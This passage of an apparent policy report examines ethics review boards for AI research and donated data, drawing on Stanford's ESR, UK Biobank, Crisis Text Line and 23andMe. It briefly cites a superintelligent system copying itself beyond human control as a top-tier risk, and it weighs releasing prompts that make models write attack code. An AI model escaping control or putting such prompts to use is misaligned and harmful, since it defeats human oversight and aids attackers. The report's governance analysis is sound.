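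These are all self-reports, and there are several reasons to doubt them. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review. A third of the lead researchers did not answer the survey. The review had recommended funding for those who did, which probably left them well disposed towards it. The review's founders evaluated it themselves, although they brought in other researchers for the interviews. A change in a project's design also does not necessarily reduce harm, and the evaluation had no comparison group of similar projects without a review.

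The ESR has since grown. In a submission to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth $67 million in AI research funds. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The ESR now gives applicants a template with questions such as whose interests the project leaves out. The submission does not include the number of projects the ESR advised against or any new measurement of whether the review changes research.

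The foundation had asked for advice because of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The law tells the foundation to bring ethical, social, safety and security considerations into its grant review (AERA, 2024). Applicants already describe how their work could benefit society. Stanford HAI proposed that they also describe how it could do harm, and that one or two extra reviewers join the existing panels. This would probably take less time than setting up a separate board, but the extra reviewers might struggle to be heard among colleagues there to judge the science.

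### Tiers of risk borrowed from biosafety

Two panelists read every proposal that reaches the ESR, whatever its risk. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy think tank, Jordan (2019) suggests matching the amount of review to the risk. Jordan's model is the institutional biosafety committee, which oversees genetic engineering in US laboratories. These committees date from the 1970s, when scientists paused some of their own experiments for fear of what modified organisms might do. Each has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.

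Biologists sort organisms and toxins into four risk groups according to how much harm they could do and whether anything can prevent or treat it. Jordan proposes four similar groups for AI, with a local committee at each institution and a national committee for the riskiest work.

| Risk group | Possible effect on people | Jordan's example | Usual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to their welfare or ability to make decisions | A game that adapts to the player | Researchers notify the local committee |
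| 2 | Limited interference, unless someone takes countermeasures in time | A diagnostic tool that erodes doctors' own skills | Local committee must approve |
| 3 | Significant interference, including with their sense of self | A system that people bond with emotionally | Local committee must approve, and national committee advises or reviews |
| 4 | Irreparable interference, with countermeasures a distant prospect | A superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control | Local and national committees both review |

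The local committee would have at least seven members, including experts in AI and at least one person from outside the institution. As AI systems became more capable, one member would speak on their behalf, much as veterinarians do for laboratory animals. The committee would assess only the risk of harm, not the quality of the research methods or the value of AI research in general.

The comparison with biology is limited because the danger of an AI model depends heavily on who uses it and what they connect it to, and can change with the next update. A given virus is about as dangerous in one laboratory as in another, so a laboratory can look up its risk group in a list. Jordan's example for group 3 was a robot child from a science fiction film. Seven years later, many teenagers use AI for companionship, so research that Jordan would have sent to a national committee now resembles an ordinary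 consumer product.

The proposal would also miss some of the work that most needs review. Jordan exempts researchers who buy a commercial AI system to study its characteristics, which is roughly what the hypothetical nonprofit does when it tests a widely used model for dangerous capabilities. Jordan does want additional review of "dual-use" research, meaning work that others could turn into a weapon or a threat to public safety. But this part of the proposal focuses on people who develop dangerous tools, and it is unclear whether it would cover someone who publishes a test result about an existing tool.

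### Adding societal harm to existing committees

Universities could instead ask their existing research ethics committees to consider harm to society. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, recommends this. The report is based on published research, workshops with 42 members of public and private research institutions, and eight interviews. The institute found that many committees were poorly equipped even for their present work. Members are often unpaid volunteers with little time and no training in AI. Their principles come from medicine, where researchers usually meet their subjects. These principles are poorly suited to research in which someone downloads a dataset about strangers. Partners in a joint project may get different answers from different committees, and companies often keep their committees'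 decisions secret.

The institute gives examples of controversial research that passed ethics review, including software said to recognise homosexuality or criminality from images. It also notes that companies were selling text-to-image tools less than a year after the first research on them appeared, which suggests there may be little time to correct a mistake. The report recommends that researchers write a statement on the societal impact of their work, and that committees review high-risk projects more than once, for example at data collection and again before publication. It also recommends that committees include the perspectives of people the research will affect, and that institutions pay for the time reviews take.

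The University of Oxford was less sure that its committees could take on societal harm. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a half-day workshop of researchers and ethics committee members in March 2024. The participants agreed that the existing principles and committees were a good basis for reviewing AI research, and made seven recommendations, including criteria for high-risk and low-risk AI research, a panel of specialists to advise the committees, and a register of AI studies. They also suggested trying a "rolling review" of projects that are likely to change, because the best AI technique for a study may be out of date before the study begins. The university is setting up the panel and the register.

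The participants found it much harder to say what a committee should do about wider effects on society and the environment. For example, nobody had guidance on how to decide whether a committee should let a cancer study use more electricity than an art project, or on whether that question should come up at the ethics review or when a funder awards the money. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders, and the committees that control access to data banks, may be better placed to judge such matters.

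The workshop is weak evidence against the Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendation because it was short and many participants were researchers, who benefit from lighter review. Still, the suggestion about data banks would suit the invented nonprofit, which controls access to its donated conversations. A company that asks for the conversations has to state its purpose, which reviewers can judge more easily than every possible purpose.

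### Boards required by a funder or by law

The European Union also makes ethics review a condition of research funding. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research programme, assess the ethical issues in their own proposals, and independent experts examine the proposals that raise serious ones. The experts may require a project to appoint an independent ethics adviser, or a board of several advisers if the issues are complex. The adviser's reports go to the European Commission or the agency that manages the grant, so the funder learns of problems that the project team might prefer not to disclose. However, the team normally chooses the adviser and pays them out of the grant, which gives the adviser some reason to soften criticism. The EU's AI Act adds little to this oversight because, as Kerasidou and colleagues note, it does not directly cover scientific research.

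A funder can make an ethics review hard to avoid by withholding money until the review is complete, but only a disinterested funder should have this power. If the AI company that helps fund the hypothetical nonprofit had it, the company could delay tests of its own products.

China requires ethics committees by regulation, regardless of who funds the research. The general rules, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), cover research on people and animals, as well as other work that could create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A committee's remit therefore includes harm to society. An organisation that works on AI must set up a committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas, and must give it the staff, office space and money it needs.

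*(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, as translated into English by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires a committee to have at least seven members, including experts in the relevant science and in fields such as ethics and law. The committee must include both men and women, and people from outside the organisation. It writes its own charter and conflict-of-interest rules. Outsiders need not be in the majority, so a company can fill most of the seats with its employees. A committee of seven would be a heavy burden for an organisation of 12 people like the invented nonprofit.

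Ten Chinese government departments adopted separate trial measures for AI on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), and published them in early April. The measures are now in force. Reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness, and whether people can control and trust the system, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports. They must also check details such as how developers selected their training data. Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* describes four procedures: general review, simplified review, emergency review, and re-examination by experts. Local authorities may set up service centres that review projects on commission, which could spare a small organisation much of the work.

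After the first review, outside experts must re-examine AI projects that the government considers especially risky. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* lists three categories: technology that can mobilise public opinion, highly autonomous decision-making, and deep integration of humans and machines. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) describes the last category as systems that significantly affect people's behaviour, psychological state or physical health. A service centre that carried out a project's first review may not re-examine it. This is a sensible precaution, because reviewers who approved a project have a reason to defend their decision.

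Companies have some reason to comply with the measures, because they must submit proof of an ethics review when they file their algorithms with the government, Geopolitechs reports. But there is little experience of how the system works. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the industry ministry announced a pilot programme to find practical ways of carrying out the reviews, in the regions that host national AI pilot zones.

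The committees' stated purpose also creates a political difficulty. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of an earlier draft, describes that purpose as confirming that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. Under that definition, an AI tool that helped citizens organise a protest, or research showing how a chatbot censors its answers, could count as harmful. An organisation elsewhere could copy the second review by outsiders, but it would need a narrower definition of societal harm that excluded embarrassment to the authorities.

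### Whether reviewers can foresee harm

The main objection to all these reviews is that nobody can predict how society will use research, so reviewers will miss real harms and block useful work because of imaginary ones.

The first half of the objection is partly right. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that committees struggle to anticipate bias and misuse, which may appear only late in a project or after it. Bernstein and colleagues accept that the ESR will miss things, and imagine it approving a hospital algorithm that later turns out to be racially biased. The panel found new risks in 26 of 35 projects, which shows that outsiders think of possibilities that researchers overlook. But the evaluation took place too early to check whether the panel's warnings came true.

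However, many of the risks reviewers raise don't require much foresight. Bias, the most common one at Stanford, has appeared in so many AI systems that a reviewer can reasonably ask any team to test for it. Misuse is harder to deal with, sometimes because an obvious risk has no obvious remedy. Stanford HAI describes a team that planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. The researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel asked for stronger measures. The team then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. It went back to the ESR, which began to develop its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

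Reviewers can also make up for poor foresight by reviewing projects again later. The Ada Lovelace Institute's review before publication and Oxford's rolling review would both do this. The Chinese draft also set deadlines. According to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* (2026), committees would generally have reviewed approved projects again at least every 12 months, or every six months if outside experts had re-examined them. Reviewers have better information later, but by then the researchers may have released a model they cannot take back.

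Another reply is that the review is useful even if the reviewers predict nothing, because it makes researchers think about possible harms. Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* takes this view and presents the ESR as an example of ethical reflection rather than mere compliance. One engineer told the Stanford interviewers that the team had spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology to avoid embarrassing itself in front of the panel. However, *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative* (2024), which presents a template for assessing the societal impact of research, warns that researchers who complete the template may wrongly believe they have found every possible harm.

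There is less evidence for the second half of the objection, that reviewers will block useful work. The ESR recommended every project in its first year, though it might become less lenient, since at least one panelist wanted to veto several projects. Most of the researchers interviewed (11 of 16) thought the ESR should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, but five of them wanted it to work with the researchers first. Engineers were more hesitant. One argued that worrying research will happen anyway, and that ethical concerns about its results make it more important to study. This is a good argument for testing whether AI models can help with cyberattacks, but a weaker one for publishing the prompts that worked.

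Bernstein and colleagues reply that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can still look for money elsewhere. This is true as long as few funders have such a review. If most adopted one, a handful of panels could decide which questions researchers studied, and two panels might disagree about the same project, as IRBs did about the veterans' study. The Stanford team had not yet tested how consistent its panelists' specific concerns were.

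Ethics review is more likely to delay projects and add paperwork than to reject them outright. Jordan warns that rigid procedures take time and money from research, and that frustrated researchers may evade committees that have too few resources or no proper appeals process. Some participants in the Oxford workshop feared that committees would treat every project that uses AI as high-risk, even one that used it only to turn findings into art. At Stanford, one engineer called the last round of questions busy work that would not change the research.

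Talking with researchers can prevent some of this waste. The ESR's panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The researcher explained that living close to the ice did not make sea-level change matter more to those communities, and the panel dropped the question. A reviewer using a compulsory form might have insisted on an answer.

A medical researcher at Stanford objected that the ESR suffers no consequences if it approves a project that later does harm. The researcher assumed that an IRB would be in serious trouble if it approved too many bad experiments, and doubted that the ESR should have much say over funding until it faced a similar risk. GAO found that federal agencies inspect few IRBs, which suggests that the researcher overestimated that risk. But the objection still applies to any board that wants the power to stop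 a project. Bernstein and colleagues propose that, after a mistake, the ESR might publish a short statement acknowledging the problem and consider how to do better.

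## What the board decides over the life of a dataset

An ethics oversight board that stays with a dataset can advise or decide on questions that arise from the first consent form to the day the organisation closes. A dataset can outlast dozens of studies, and its managers have to keep deciding who may use it, whether the original consent covers a new use, and what to tell data donors when something goes wrong. By contrast, Stanford's panel normally reviews a project before the researchers receive funding, and an IRB approves particular studies.

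| Stage | The board's question | Example from the invented nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and consent | What is the data for, and do donors understand and accept that? | Does "research on AI" include improving a company's chatbot? |
| Collection | Is the organisation taking more than it needs, or taking it from people who cannot freely agree? | Does a study need whole chat histories? |
| Storage | Who can see the data, and how long is there a reason to keep it? | Which of the 12 staff can read the conversations? |
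| Access by outsiders | Does the request fit what donors agreed to, and could the organisation detect misuse? | May the nonprofit's funder have a copy? |
| Publication | Could the published material identify or endanger anyone? | Would a donor's colleagues recognise a quoted message? |
| Breach or complaint | Who must know, how soon, and what should stop in the meantime? | Can the nonprofit still reach its donors? |
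| Transfer or closure | Would donors accept the new holder, and can they leave first? | Who gets the conversations if the money runs out? |

A board of part-time outsiders cannot answer these questions for every file and request, but it can write rules for routine cases and look closely at unusual ones. UK Biobank, Crisis Text Line and 23andMe have all held intimate data about very large numbers of people and had outside advisers on ethics or privacy. Their experience shows that the value of outside advice depends heavily on when the advisers become involved and what they see.

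### Consent to uses that nobody can foresee

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds health records, test results and biological samples from about 500,000 volunteers. They joined between 2006 and 2010 and agreed to let researchers around the world use their data for health research in the public interest, although nobody could tell them which studies would follow. Laurie, Hunt and Richards (2009) write in *UK Biobank Ethics and Governance Council* that this broad consent was a main reason for creating an independent Ethics and Governance Council. They were the council's chair, secretary and vice-chair, so their account is sympathetic to it.

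UK Biobank's main funders, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, set up the council in 2004. It monitored whether the project kept to its Ethics and Governance Framework, a published statement of its commitments, and advised on the interests of participants and the public. The project also needed approval from a research ethics committee, but British committees generally approve a project once and do not follow its progress. The council met four times a year and also held public meetings, which attracted some people who had refused to join the study.

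The council could judge a new use by asking whether a "reasonable participant" would have expected it when they joined. The answer depends heavily on how someone describes the use. A volunteer in 2007 would have expected scientists to look for patterns in blood tests, but perhaps not an AI company to train a commercial product on them, even though both descriptions could fit the same project.

The council also declined to rule on uses before anyone had applied. When two critics raised the possibility of using biobank tissue in somatic-cell nuclear transfer, a cloning technique, the council's chair, Laurie, replied that whether to allow it would depend on the science, participants' expectations and social attitudes at the time of an application. This lets the council take account of changes in opinion, but a volunteer who firmly objects to cloning would want to know before giving blood whether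 it would be allowed.

Much of the council's early work concerned the details of consent. It advised UK Biobank to tell volunteers plainly that foreign and commercial researchers might use their data. Both kinds of access later caused disputes. The council also received two reports a year on complaints and people's reasons for withdrawing, which could show early that a policy was unpopular.

UK Biobank had promised in the framework to destroy all of a participant's health information if they withdrew completely, but in 2007 it found that its backup and audit systems made this impossible. The council questioned the engineer who had designed the systems. It decided that the most important promise was that no researcher would use the data again, and UK Biobank could still keep that one. UK Biobank then rewrote the framework and the information leaflet, and both bodies explained the change on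 their websites. This was a sensible fix, though people who had already joined may never have looked at either website. The invented nonprofit could avoid the problem by checking whether it can delete a conversation from its backups before it promises to.

Other projects have studied this model. Our Future Health, a newer British study that aims to recruit up to five million people, had an advisory group write its framework. The resulting *Ethics and governance framework* (2021) mentions UK Biobank as an example to learn from.

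### How a data access committee judges a request

A data access committee decides which outsiders may use a collection. This decision is unusually important at UK Biobank, because the charity's research ethics approval covers the whole collection. UK Biobank's *Ethics* explains that researchers usually need no separate ethical clearance. The charity's Access Committee may therefore be the only committee that considers whether a particular project is acceptable.

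UK Biobank follows the Five Safes, a framework based on a model from the UK's Office for National Statistics. UK Biobank (2026), the report of an internal investigation, describes the requirements. The project must be health research in the public interest. Staff check that the lead researcher is genuine. The researcher's institution signs an agreement, normally for three years, to keep the data secure, not to pass it on, and to delete it at the end. The data must contain no names, addresses or other direct identifiers. Researchers must work in a secure setting, and UK Biobank reviews what they publish.

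Broader requests for data are harder to judge. At first, UK Biobank required researchers to state a specific question and gave them only the data for it. From about 2016, it also accepted exploratory projects, in which researchers search large datasets for patterns. A committee can see that a study of asthma doesn't need psychiatric records, but it can't rule out data this way when researchers are looking for any interesting pattern.

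A committee also judges a plan, and researchers may later depart from it. From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download data to their own computers. In 2024 it moved most researchers to an online platform and blocked direct downloads. They could still export their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. By June 2026, about 700 institutions whose agreements had ended had not confirmed deleting their data. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that oversight should therefore continue after an organisation grants access, and that institutions should be accountable for what later happens to the data.

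### UK Biobank's advisers and the data for sale

UK Biobank's original council had only advisory power and could not stop a project, although a 2003 government White Paper had envisaged a veto over uses that harmed participants' interests or could damage the study's reputation. The council usually gave its criticism informally. If it was not satisfied with the response, it could complain to the governing board or the funders, or state publicly that UK Biobank should or should not do something.

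An international review panel called UK Biobank's ethical governance exemplary in 2007. McHale (2011), in *Accountability, Governance and Biobanks*, asked whether such an advisory body was a guardian or a "toothless tiger". The right to speak publicly gives the advisers some influence, because UK Biobank depends on its volunteers' trust. But a public warning would damage the study, so advisers who want it to succeed have a strong reason to keep quiet.

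The UK Biobank Ethics and Governance Council was less active by 2016. According to its annual review, it met three times in the 15 months to March 2017 and was discussing its role with the funders. In 2018 an Ethics Advisory Committee replaced it. The council had recommended this change, arguing that the project was developing quickly and that advisers inside the organisation could oversee it more effectively (UK Biobank, 2018).

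The new committee is closer to decisions but less independent. Under its terms of reference (UK Biobank, 2025), the governing board appoints all the committee's members, who may include up to three directors, four outsiders and two participants. A director chairs the committee, and a quorum requires at least one director. The committee can choose its own topics, question employees and pay for outside advice. It looks at an individual access request only if the Access Committee asks it to or if it sees a clear and important ethical or legal issue. Its minutes go to the governing board, and the terms do not mention a right to speak publicly.

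Disputes over access have continued under both bodies' policies. Thirty-one participants withdrew after newspapers reported on insurance companies' use of the data, and 166 withdrew after reports about researchers in China. The Guardian investigated whether a group interested in "race science" had obtained data. UK Biobank replied that the group's statements were unreliable and that it would revoke the access of any researcher shown to have misused data. In March 2026, Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026) reported that researchers had unintentionally put participants' data, including hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people, on public websites. UK Biobank assured participants that it had not been hacked and that the files did not identify them.

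A more serious case followed within weeks. On April 14, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff found three listings, including one for records of all 500,000 participants. In two cases, the hospitals blamed a postgraduate and a temporary employee who had no right to use the platform and had got in through a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but it had to rely largely on what the hospitals told it.

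The ethics advisers had little part in the response to the leak. The chair of the Ethics Advisory Committee, who is also a director, attended an April 20 meeting where directors discussed it. A government minister told Parliament about the leak on April 23 in *2026 Statement on UK Biobank Data* (Murray, 2026). UK Biobank informed the outside members of its committees on April 27, four days after the public learned of it. The ethics committee's remit includes advising on communication with participants, but its outside members had no chance to comment on the first announcement.

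UK Biobank began emailing participants on April 28 and sent its last letters on May 7. The investigators found that the timing upset participants more than anything else, particularly those who heard the news from the media first. Even so, only 158 of the about 425,000 participants the charity could contact had confirmed their withdrawal by May 22.

The investigators recommended telling a committee of the governing board about any incident within 24 hours, checking all files that leave the platform, and auditing whether institutions had deleted old data. They also wanted research into whether new AI models could re-identify participants. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre praised the investigation as comprehensive. The campaign group medConfidential objected in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* that UK Biobank's general counsel had served as the investigation's secretary.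 The report describes the delays frankly, but the investigators included the chairs of the access and ethics committees, who had helped to oversee the system they were examining.

An independent council would probably not have prevented the leak, since the missing safeguard was a technical check on files. But it could have asked years earlier how many institutions had confirmed deletion, and it could have published the answer.

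The research ethics system also responded. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) announced an investigation into whether there had been a serious breach of the project's approval. That approval had been due for review that month, but UK Biobank had obtained a six-month extension. The platform stayed closed for about half a year. In October, UK Biobank's chief executive wrote that an outside security company had found that the platform met its requirements, and in mid-November the charity was still waiting for official permission to reopen it in stages, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026).

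### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is a US nonprofit whose volunteers exchange text messages with people in crisis. It had handled 219 million messages by early 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Suicide hotline ends data sharing with own for-profit after ethics concerns*. After removing identifying details, it shared conversations with Loris.ai, a company that used them to build customer service AI. The software helped agents understand customers' feelings, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. The nonprofit owned part of the company, and for a time the same person ran both.

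Politico revealed the arrangement on January 28, 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it three days later. The governing board had known about the arrangement from the start, and The Hedgehog Review (2022) reports that the directors had approved it. Ordinary governance had therefore worked as designed and still produced a result that many people found shocking.

It is unclear what Crisis Text Line's data ethics committee knew about the nonprofit's agreement with Loris, or whether the committee ever reviewed it. The nonprofit's website listed the committee as an advisory panel of experts. Several members co-wrote a 2019 paper connected with the nonprofit's data sharing for academic research. Critics later complained that the paper did not mention Loris, although the company already existed. Crisis Text Line answered that its advisers were unpaid volunteers and that it knew of no conflict of interest.

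Another outside opinion covered much less than Crisis Text Line implied. In its defence, the nonprofit quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had called it "a model steward of personal data" in 2018. The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* reports EPIC's reply that it had discussed only how the nonprofit removed identifiers before sharing data with academics. EPIC had carried out no technical review, and nobody had told it about Loris. An organisation could misuse an ethics oversight board's approval in the same way, so the board should state in each opinion exactly which recipient and which use it considered.

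EPIC also argued that commercial research on such messages is wrong no matter how thoroughly the identifying details are removed. The usual defence is that texters had agreed. They received a document on privacy and data sharing before the conversation began, but critics doubted that they understood it, according to Silicon Republic. Someone thinking about suicide is unlikely to study a privacy policy, or to refuse its terms if that seems to mean losing help. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, treats the case as an example of how difficult consent is on the internet.

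Under public pressure, Crisis Text Line told Loris to return or delete the data it had received, and acknowledged that its consent process should be clear to anyone in crisis. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, danah boyd, a founding director who had chaired the governing board, wrote that the directors had concluded they were wrong to share the data. An outsider who had asked beforehand whether texters would be surprised could have raised the same objection with much less harm.

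### The sale of 23andMe's data

23andMe, which sold DNA tests to consumers, went bankrupt in 2025. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, then bought the company's assets, including the genetic data that customers had entrusted to 23andMe.

A group of law professors wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that the sale exposed gaps in genetic privacy law. In a letter to TTAM, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) pointed out that a leak could expose customers' relatives, who had never dealt with either organisation. However, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta (2025) reminded Wojcicki that the province's privacy law would still protect information that 23andMe had collected there.

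TTAM, the nonprofit now called 23andMe Research Institute, had promised a privacy advisory board and announced one in October 2025, after the purchase. It named the chief privacy officer of a large hospital company and two law professors, Fred Cate and Jonathan Zittrain, to the board (23andMe Research Institute, 2025). The board advises on protecting 23andMe members' information, on privacy regulation, and on the effects of new technologies and services.

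The board exists, but there is little to judge it by. The announcement gives it no power to decide anything and does not mention how often it meets, how long members serve or whether it will publish its advice. The institute does not appear to have published any of the board's advice since. The board was created after the sale, so it could not advise on whether customers should have a chance to delete their data before it changed hands.

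A board can settle such questions while an organisation is still healthy. It might recommend that the organisation name an acceptable successor in advance, give donors time to withdraw before any transfer, and delete the data if no such successor agrees to take it. The invented nonprofit has a particular reason to do this, because if it ran out of money, its most likely rescuer would be the AI company that already funds it, and the donated conversations would be the nonprofit's most valuable asset. How far such a rule would bind a court or a buyer is a separate legal question.

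### Releasing dangerous-capability data

An organisation can protect the people described in personal data by removing their names or asking for their consent again. Neither helps with dangerous-capability data. A prompt that makes a model write working attack code is just as dangerous with names removed, and nobody can take it back from people who have read it.

Secrecy can also cause harm, because outsiders cannot find mistakes in a test if they cannot see how the hypothetical nonprofit ran it. The developer can then dismiss the result, and people go on using a model that may be unsafe. A board would have four main options.

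The nonprofit could release everything. Other researchers could then repeat the test, and the public would not have to trust the nonprofit's word. This makes sense when attackers already know the method or the developer has fixed the fault. But a full release may spoil the test for later use, because future models could learn the questions during training.

A summary might give only the model's name, the type of attack and how often the model succeeded. Hospitals and governments could act on that, but readers could not check the result, and attackers would learn which model to try.

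The nonprofit could instead show the details only to vetted researchers. The questions a data access committee asks about the project, the people and the setting apply here too. UK Biobank's experience suggests that such a system fails when users share accounts and nobody checks the files they export. Dangerous material adds a further weakness, because a reader can remember a short prompt without copying any file.

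The most restrictive choice is to publish nothing. The nonprofit should normally still tell the developer about the fault in private, because otherwise the fault will remain. But if it tells nobody else, the public cannot know whether the developer has done anything.

To choose among these options, the board would need to know how much the material adds to what attackers can already find, who needs the details to reduce the danger, and whether a fix exists. Few ethicists or lawyers can answer the technical part, so the board would need a specialist's help. When the answers are uncertain, the board has good reason to start with the more cautious option, since the nonprofit can release more later.

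But delay suits the developer, and a temporary restriction can easily become permanent, so the board should set a date to reconsider it. People who find flaws in ordinary software often give its maker 90 days before they publish. An AI developer may need longer, or may never remove the fault completely. The nonprofit could then publish a summary at the deadline and withhold the prompts for as long as they still trigger the fault. The nonprofit should write the deadline into its rules before any test begins, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing a date to please its funder.

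### An AI company's request to the invented nonprofit

Suppose the AI company that funds the hypothetical nonprofit asks for all the donated conversations so that it can make its chatbot respond better to people in distress. To decide on this access request, the board must also consider the earlier and later stages of the dataset's life.

The members would start with the consent form. If donors agreed only to academic research, the nonprofit would have to ask them again and leave out anyone who did not reply. If the form refers to "research that makes AI safer", the decision is harder, because a reasonable donor might expect a study of how chatbots fail suicidal users, but probably not the use of their messages to train a commercial product. Removing names would not resolve this, for the reason EPIC gave in the Loris case.

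The board should also ask why the company needs the whole collection. The company's stated purpose requires only the conversations in which someone is in distress, perhaps a few hundred, though these are also the most sensitive.

The nonprofit would also have to rely on the company's promise to delete any file it received, as UK Biobank did with the 700 institutions that never confirmed deletion. Deleting the file would not be enough if the company had trained a model on it. UK Biobank's investigators saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them.

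A safer arrangement would keep the conversations on the nonprofit's own computers. The company would send its questions or analysis software, the nonprofit's staff would run the analysis, and one of them would read every result before sending it to the company. UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, because tens of thousands of researchers use its data. A nonprofit with 12 staff could check the results of a single study, especially if the company paid for the staff's time.

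If the company needs more than summaries and error rates to improve its chatbot, it could write its own training examples based on the failures the study found, or recruit people willing to donate chats for training. Both would cost more than using the existing collection, but the existing donors have no duty to save the company money.

The managers who negotiate the company's grant to the nonprofit should not be the only people who explain the company's access request to the board, and the board should know whether the company has linked the grant to the request. It could also ask whether the nonprofit would give a rival company the same access on the same terms. If not, the company is probably getting something in return for its money.

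If the board supported a limited study, it could attach conditions for the later stages. The nonprofit would announce the study and let donors withdraw before it began. The nonprofit would also keep the right to publish the results, including any that embarrassed the company. The company would have to report a suspected leak within a day, and the agreement would end if the company were acquired.

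Several of these conditions work only if the nonprofit can contact its donors. UK Biobank had lost touch with about 9,000 of its participants by 2026. The hypothetical nonprofit might have kept no addresses, to protect donors if someone stole the conversations. But it could not ask those donors about a new use or warn them of a leak. It would also have to leave their conversations out of the company's study if the original consent did not clearly cover it.

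## Who sits on the board and who appoints them

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who its members are, how it makes decisions and whether its decisions are binding, and what resources it needs. The answers depend on one another. For example, a board that can only advise needs members whom managers take seriously, which is a reason to appoint senior people.

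Choosing members needs particular care, because the wrong choice can end a board before it starts work. Google closed its AI ethics council a week after announcing it, partly because of protests against two of its members.

### Size and expertise

Most company ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members, according to Schuett and colleagues. A larger board can handle more cases and include more kinds of people, but its members find it harder to agree. In a small one, a single conflict of interest matters more. The invented nonprofit is small and would probably face only a few difficult cases a year, so seven members should be enough. They could be divided like this:

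| Seat | A question this member might ask |
|---|---|
| Research ethics | Did donors understand that the nonprofit might keep their chats for decades? |
| Privacy law | Could a court order the nonprofit to hand over the conversations? |
| AI security | Does this prompt tell attackers anything they could not easily find elsewhere? |
| The field studied, such as clinical psychology | Does a study of suicidal messages need whole chat histories? |
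| Data donors (two seats) | Would I have expected this company to read my messages? |
| Lay member with no ties to AI or research | Can an ordinary reader understand this consent form? |

Nobody in the table represents a donor's husband who appears in the chats, or a man whose wrongful arrest is in the incident database. A board can't have a seat for everyone its decisions might affect, but it can invite people for particular cases. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) quotes international guidelines for health research that advise ethics committees to invite advocacy groups when a study involves vulnerable people.

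Employees know things that outsiders don't, such as how the backup system works, but they can't easily vote against the person who sets their salary. The simplest solution is for employees to attend, answer questions and leave before the vote. If the charter does give insiders votes, it should limit their share at each meeting as well as on the whole board. Otherwise, on a board of three insiders and four outsiders with a quorum of four, the three insiders could meet with one outsider and outvote that person.

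### Evidence on lay members

Most of the evidence on what lay members contribute comes from research ethics committees, which have included them for decades. An American IRB needs only one nonscientist, while committees in Britain's National Health Service have up to 18 members, a third of them lay, according to *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* explains that the World Health Organization recommends having enough lay members to influence discussions and decisions.

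*The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) is based on recordings of 17 IRB meetings at large medical research centres and interviews with 15 community members, who had no other tie to the institution, and 152 other members and staff. Community members were seldom the main reviewer of an application. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in the same role, although they paid more attention to confidentiality. They participated much more when they were not assigned as reviewers, and then concentrated on what the consent form told participants. Lidz and colleagues concluded that these members offered a nonscientist's view more than they represented the community.

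Surveys also suggest that lay members concentrate on consent. In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, a survey at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), nearly three quarters of the nonscientists who answered regarded the consent document as their main duty, though only about 25 answered. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that nonscientists at the NIH felt their colleagues listened to them, while lay and outside members at academic medical centres felt ill prepared and not respected.

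Tumilty and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of committee membership and found little evidence on which mix of members works best. Scientists often dominated the discussion, and lay members relied on them for most matters other than the consent form. In one of the studies, nonscientists on ethics committees thought they lacked expertise, while members of community advisory boards considered themselves experts on their own communities.

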